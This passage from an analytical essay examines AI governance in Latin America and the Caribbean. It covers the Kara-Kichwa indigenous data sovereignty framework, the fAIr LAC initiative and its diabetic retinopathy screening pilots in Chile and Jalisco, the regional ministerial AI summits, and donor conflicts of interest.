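Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that indigenous peoples should control data about their people, knowledge and territories. *A Framework for Kara-Kichwa Data Sovereignty in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Flores, Flores and colleagues, 2026) bases its version on the customary law of the Kara-Kichwa people of Ecuador. It counts information about land, water and biodiversity as indigenous data, so its rules would cover a map of jaguars as fully as a photograph of a person.

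They say that outsiders need explicit consent from the community's legitimate representatives, acting with its assembly, before collecting anything. The community owns the data and keeps it under indigenous authority. Storing it elsewhere requires an agreement that combines customary law with elements of an ordinary contract. Consent is ongoing, and the community can withdraw it if the project no longer fits its aims.

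McKalee Steen, a citizen of the Cherokee Nation, and Magali de Bruyn make a similar demand in a commentary for Mongabay. Both work at the University of California, Berkeley. They define indigenous digital sovereignty as a nation's right to govern how its data is collected, owned and used, and want developers to design AI tools with indigenous partners rather than for them. They leave open whether traditional ecological knowledge should go into AI systems at all.

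Gómez Mont and these authors all value indigenous knowledge in conservation and think that outside institutions have given the people who hold it too little say. None of them rejects technology as such. In *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas*, a report for UNESCO, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2023) also want indigenous people to create technology, not merely be studied with it, and argue that inclusion must lead to autonomy and sovereignty. Claudia Del Pozo of C Minds commented on a draft of the report, which shows that the organisation knew of this stronger position but does not show that it adopted it.

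The CEIBA Council and the Kara-Kichwa framework differ on who makes the final decision. If the council had 20 members, five of them indigenous, and the other 15 wanted to license the forest recordings to a company, the five could argue against it and still lose the vote. Even if indigenous members had a majority, most would come from other places, and a leader from the Colombian Amazon has no obvious authority over a forest in Yucatán. Under the Kara-Kichwa framework, the community whose forest it is would make the decision.

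People who are promised a place in a decision may still be unable to take part. Steen and de Bruyn write that indigenous participants were shut out of COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, despite promises of entry badges, and that travel and accommodation costs kept many others away.

Data sovereignty can make regional mapping harder. Jaguars cross boundaries, so if one community withdraws, it could leave a gap in a map that its neighbours rely on. A regional council would be useful for persuading communities to share data and for agreeing on common methods. Flores and colleagues allow for such cooperation, since they expect communities to make agreements with outsiders and with one another.

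Another difficulty is disagreement within a community. Flores and colleagues give women, young people and elders roles in governing data, but they do not explain what happens if an assembly overrules the women in it. Gómez Mont's warning against treating women as a single group also applies to indigenous communities. The framework is also an untested proposal. It relies partly on Ecuador's constitution, which has no force in Mexico, and Flores and colleagues expect some communities to adopt only parts of the framework.

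Gómez Mont does not appear to have said whether indigenous communities should own such data or be able to stop an AI project. A council could meet much of the stronger demand with one rule requiring a community's agreement to start or continue a project on its land or to reuse its data. This rule would fit her wish for communities to define the frameworks, but she does not propose it in the article.

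## Regional cooperation and AI for social needs

C Minds's jaguar project applied AI to one local problem. Two years before it began, Gómez Mont co-wrote a report on how Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole could use AI for social and environmental purposes. The report presents the joint views of Gómez Mont and three co-authors, including Claudia Del Pozo of C Minds.

### The 2020 report

*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020) surveys the region and then describes 12 countries one by one. The Inter-American Development Bank published it and gives its date as 30 May 2020.

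They tie "social good" to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' list of aims in areas such as poverty, health, education and the environment. AI serves the social good when it supports those goals and people adopt it ethically and responsibly. This definition is broad enough to include software that detects eye disease, but it could also include a system that ranks poor families for benefits, where a mistake might cost a family its income. The goals also don't specify who should decide whether to use a system, so most of the protection has to come from the safeguards around each project.

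They conclude that the region needs to respond faster to its social and environmental problems, and that AI can help. The lack of information about what people in the region had already tried was an obstacle, so the report covers use cases as well as policies. C Minds had worked with the bank to design fAIr LAC, the initiative for which they wrote the report, so they were not outside evaluators. The country descriptions are now out of date because they predate the UNESCO Recommendation, the European Union's AI Act and the spread of chatbots.

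### How fAIr LAC works

The bank launched fAIr LAC in 2019 with several partners. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023), a case study for the bank, cites a project in the Argentine province of Salta as a warning. In 2018 a team there used people's data without their consent to build a model that predicted teenage pregnancies among poor people. The project stopped, partly because the team had been secretive about the data and had barely involved the population.

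fAIr LAC has three lines of work. It tests AI on social problems in the field and is supposed to publish the failures as well as the successes. It also helps start-ups, and it brings citizens, companies and governments together to discuss AI. Alongside the pilots, the bank and its partners produce tools meant to guarantee minimum standards and improve the quality of data and models. These tools aren't law, and a ministry outside the initiative can ignore them.

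Much of the work happens in four local hubs, in Jalisco, Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia. Each hub connects public and private money with local universities and technical staff, and its lessons are meant to be useful elsewhere. The bank, the state government, the university Tecnológico de Monterrey and C Minds set up the Jalisco hub. By 2023 it had supported more than 21 start-ups and run exercises on school dropout, gender violence and the early treatment of disease.

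UNESCO began with principles and then asked what each country would need to apply them. fAIr LAC instead begins with a problem in a particular place, which makes it easier to see whether anything has improved.

### An eye test in Chile and Jalisco

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors can treat it with lasers, injections or surgery if they find it early, but late diagnosis can lead to permanent blindness. In Mexico, ophthalmologists work in hospitals rather than local clinics. Only 6% of diabetic patients are referred to an ophthalmologist, although all of them should have an eye examination every year.

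One use case in the report by Gómez Mont and colleagues is DART, a Chilean eye-screening system. A technician photographs the back of the eye and software looks for signs of disease, so specialists can concentrate on the patients it flags. The main risks are that the software misses someone who is going blind or sends too many healthy people to hospital.

Arenas-Cavalli, Abarca and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool*, tested DART on 1,123 eye examinations. It detected 94.6% of the cases with disease and correctly cleared 74.3% of those without. These rates and the reported reliability of negative results imply that roughly a fifth of the examinations showed disease, so about half of DART's positive results would have been false alarms. That may be acceptable in a first screening, but hospitals need the capacity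 to see the additional patients. Some of the researchers worked for TeleDx, which makes DART, although health ministry staff and retina specialists designed the protocol. The study measured DART's accuracy but did not measure whether using it preserved patients' sight.

fAIr LAC's pilot in Jalisco, RETINA-IA, came after the 2020 report and followed patients further. Between August 2021 and March 2022, staff at three clinics in Guadalajara photographed the eyes of 1,053 people. Software made a preliminary assessment and ophthalmologists made the diagnosis. As the team gained experience, the wait for a result fell from an average of 14 days to one or two.

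| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | 633 |
| Mild or moderate retinopathy | 114 |
| Severe or proliferative (most advanced) retinopathy | 54 |
| Photograph could not be graded | 187 |
| Eye surgically removed | 65 |

According to Tejerina and colleagues, about 29% of participants arrived without knowing they had a retinal condition. The last three rows of the table add up to that share, or 306 people, but only 54 of them were diagnosed with severe disease. Most of the others had unusable photographs, and people with a missing eye presumably already knew about it.

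The same problem affects the accuracy figures. The software flagged 286 of the 306 people, or 93.5%, which is close to DART's rate. But 252 of the 306 had an ungradable photograph or a missing eye, so the rate shows little about how well the software finds dangerous disease. The case study does not show how many of the 20 people the software missed were among the other 54, who most needed treatment. If all 20 were, the software missed over a third of that group.

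The clinics referred 241 people to hospital, and 129 went. The rest had lost interest, moved house, died or stayed away for other reasons, and better software would not have helped with most of these.

A study commissioned for the pilot projects benefits worth 9.5 times the cost if the state extended the scheme to seven clinics. That figure is optimistic. It assumes eight patients per clinic per day, while the pilot averaged five to seven, and 95% of the projected benefit is higher productivity rather than government savings. Screening could still be well worth paying for.

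The pilot's most useful lessons concern ethics. The state health ministry's research ethics committee approved the protocol, but the team noticed only after work had started that nobody had fully settled the scope of patients' consent, who was legally responsible or who would store the data. The first consent form did not cover using patients' data in later studies, including work to improve AI models. The team then appointed four specialists in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance to follow the project, and restricted access to the database on their advice. fAIr LAC's *Diabetic retinopathy* lists data governance and missing protocols among the pilot's main challenges, so naming a risk was evidently not enough to deal with it. The bank deserves credit for publishing these problems and the hospital attendance figures, because another health ministry can learn more from them than from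 a success story.

### The case for acting as a region

Countries in the region share many problems, such as diabetes. They could pool scarce expertise, so that a small country would not need its own laboratory to audit an AI system. They would also have more bargaining power together. A company can easily refuse when Honduras asks how well its model works in Honduran indigenous languages, but refusing the same request from 19 governments would be harder.

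Gómez Mont's stated aim of connecting Latin America to international governance fits this last argument, but she does not appear to have made it herself. *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance*, from Latin American civil society groups and universities, argues most clearly that common positions increase the region's negotiating weight. It also calls for shared computing centres, a regional innovation fund, and audit laboratories whose results other countries would accept.

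The eye tests show that pooling is harder than it sounds. By January 2021 Chile had DART, a validated system built for a Latin American public health service. The Jalisco pilot started seven months later, but its clinics used EyeArt, a commercial system certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, instead of DART or the state government's own models. Tejerina and colleagues mention DART without explaining why Jalisco didn't use it. Jalisco may have had good reasons, such as price or the certification. Still, the two countries faced the same disease and speak the same language, and the hub belonged to an initiative created to share such experience.

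Differences between countries also make cooperation harder. The *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), known as ILIA and prepared by Chile's national AI centre, compares 19 countries. Brazil has more than 90% of the region's computing power, while over half the countries have no high-performance infrastructure. Brazil and Mexico together have 68% of the active AI researchers, and eleven countries have no doctoral programme in AI. Of the 19 countries, nine have a national strategy, three are drafting one and seven have no roadmap.

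These gaps are partly a reason to cooperate, since a country without a supercomputer or a doctoral programme gains most from access to another country's. But Brazil would supply much of what the others used, and it is large enough to negotiate alone, so a plan for shared computing has to offer it something in return, such as data, money or diplomatic support. Cooperation is easier to justify when sharing takes little from the provider. For example, Guatemala can use a Chilean audit method or a Mexican consent form without leaving Chile or Mexico worse off.

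ILIA also gives some grounds for optimism. Ecuador, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Guatemala have been improving quickly, which should allow more equal alliances, according to ILIA. Fifteen of the 19 countries do well at developing applications, which needs far less equipment than training large models. However, the region attracts only 1.12% of global AI investment. Even if the countries pooled this money, it would not pay for a competitive AI industry, so the case for working together is stronger for rules, audits and public services.

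### Ministerial summits and the civil society position

Governments have since begun to cooperate directly. Ministers and senior officials met in Santiago in October 2023 and created a working group on AI ethics. At their second summit a year later, they took up the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank.

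The roadmap has five parts: regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. In it, governments promised 11 products, most of them studies, guides and recommendations. Under infrastructure, for example, they planned to study demand for high-performance computing. Some of the topics, such as racism in AI systems for public security, matter a good deal to people who have little say over AI, but none of the 11 products would require a government to change anything.

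The third summit took place in the Dominican Republic on 25 and 26 June 2026. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (SciDev.Net, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration and a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 with much the same five parts. The declaration makes the working group permanent and sets up a regional group of specialists on disinformation. Planned products include a guide to handling disinformation incidents and an open course on AI skills.

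A permanent group is a gain because it can remind governments of what they promised. The earlier timetable is less reassuring. The 2024 roadmap allowed 12 months for most of its products and assumed annual summits, but the next summit came 20 months later. The roadmap already included a subgroup on AI and disinformation, so the 2026 specialists may be building on that work or starting it late. ILIA found in 2025 that most countries with AI strategies took part in international forums but often failed to carry out what they agreed to there. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the number of countries turning the commitments into policy matters more than the number of documents.

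Civil society groups met on 24 June, just before the ministers met, to prepare their position for the United Nations dialogue in Geneva. Thirty organisations and academic institutions from ten countries contributed. They asked for much more than the governments had agreed to, including a binding international instrument with a monitoring body, and bans on social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing based on profiling. They also wanted civil society to be able to request audits when serious risks exist.

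The human rights assessments they demand before deployment would have been appropriate for the Jalisco pilot, where an ordinary ethics review had allowed the gaps in consent, but they would also have slowed it down. fAIr LAC accepts some risk of such problems in order to learn by doing, which is easier to defend when ophthalmologists check every result than when police act on a prediction.

The civil society groups put "technological sovereignty" at the centre of international cooperation, meaning that the region should have its own computing, auditors and trained people, and help shape international standards. Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend the summit, welcomed its work on disinformation but pointed out that the word "sovereignty" is missing from the governments' agreement.

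No source was found showing that Gómez Mont had a role in any of the three summits. Neither she nor C Minds is listed as an endorser of the civil society position, though that does not mean they disagree with it.

### Partnership with large technology companies

The demand for sovereignty is partly a criticism of who owns AI. Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey, told a Vatican conference in 2026 that "a handful of corporations" control the whole chain of AI production (González, 2026). She called the way they draw wealth from minerals and people's data "extractivism". She wants AI to be a public good, with strict regulation and investment in community projects.

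In their 2024 proposals for Mexico, Ricaurte and colleagues write that many Global South countries supply natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers but have little say in how the world governs AI. The civil society position also covers the people who label data and moderate content, often in precarious conditions, and the data centres that use water where it is already scarce. A pilot project can work well without changing any of this. For example, a clinic might detect more eye disease while the state remains a customer with no influence over the technology.

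Ricaurte and colleagues come close to criticising C Minds directly. They write that Mexico's 2018 AI strategy, which drew on the study by Oxford Insights and C Minds, concentrated on commerce and industry. More generally, they object that earlier Mexican processes did not meaningfully involve the groups AI affects most. They do not accuse Gómez Mont of serving a company's interests.

Gómez Mont's New America biography lists work with Microsoft, Meta, Google and Huawei. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* names Google, Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica as its donors. All three are also on the initiative's expert advisory group, together with C Minds, universities and the digital rights organisation Coding Right. The advisers help to build fAIr LAC's tools, so companies that sell AI are helping to write ethical standards for AI while funding the initiative. This is a conflict of interest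 even if every adviser behaves well. A simple remedy would be to keep donors off the group that works on the standards, or at least to publish what they proposed.

There is still a good case for working with such companies. They have the money, engineers and computing power that most of the region lacks, and patients who are losing their sight cannot wait for a publicly owned alternative. Companies also know how their systems work, and regulators who never deal with them will find it harder to write rules that suit those systems. Even the civil society groups want the developers of the most advanced models to help pay for closing the region's gaps. But they want binding commitments rather than donations, which can stop, and they want local institutions and community leaders to manage the money for indigenous and creole languages.

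Jalisco shows what dependence on an outside supplier can look like. The state had its own models for detecting retinopathy. The Global Partnership on AI selected that work in 2020 as a responsible initiative, according to the project's entry with IRCAI, an international AI research centre. The clinics still used EyeArt, at about nine US dollars per diagnosis. For the 7,280 people in the proposed expansion, that would come to about 1.3 million pesos, or roughly 4% of the scheme's projected extra cost, so the price alone would hardly make the state dependent on the supplier.

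Control of the photographs matters more. The pilot produced eye images from local patients with diagnoses by local specialists, which a team needs to test and improve a Mexican system, and the state's developers later tried their own models on these images. Buying a foreign product may help a health ministry build its own if the ministry keeps such images, has patients' consent to reuse them and can change supplier. If the supplier keeps the images and the ministry gets only the results, Ricaurte's description fits. Even on the better terms, the ministry would probably rent computing power from a foreign company, and changing that would take the public investment that Ricaurte and the civil society groups are asking for.
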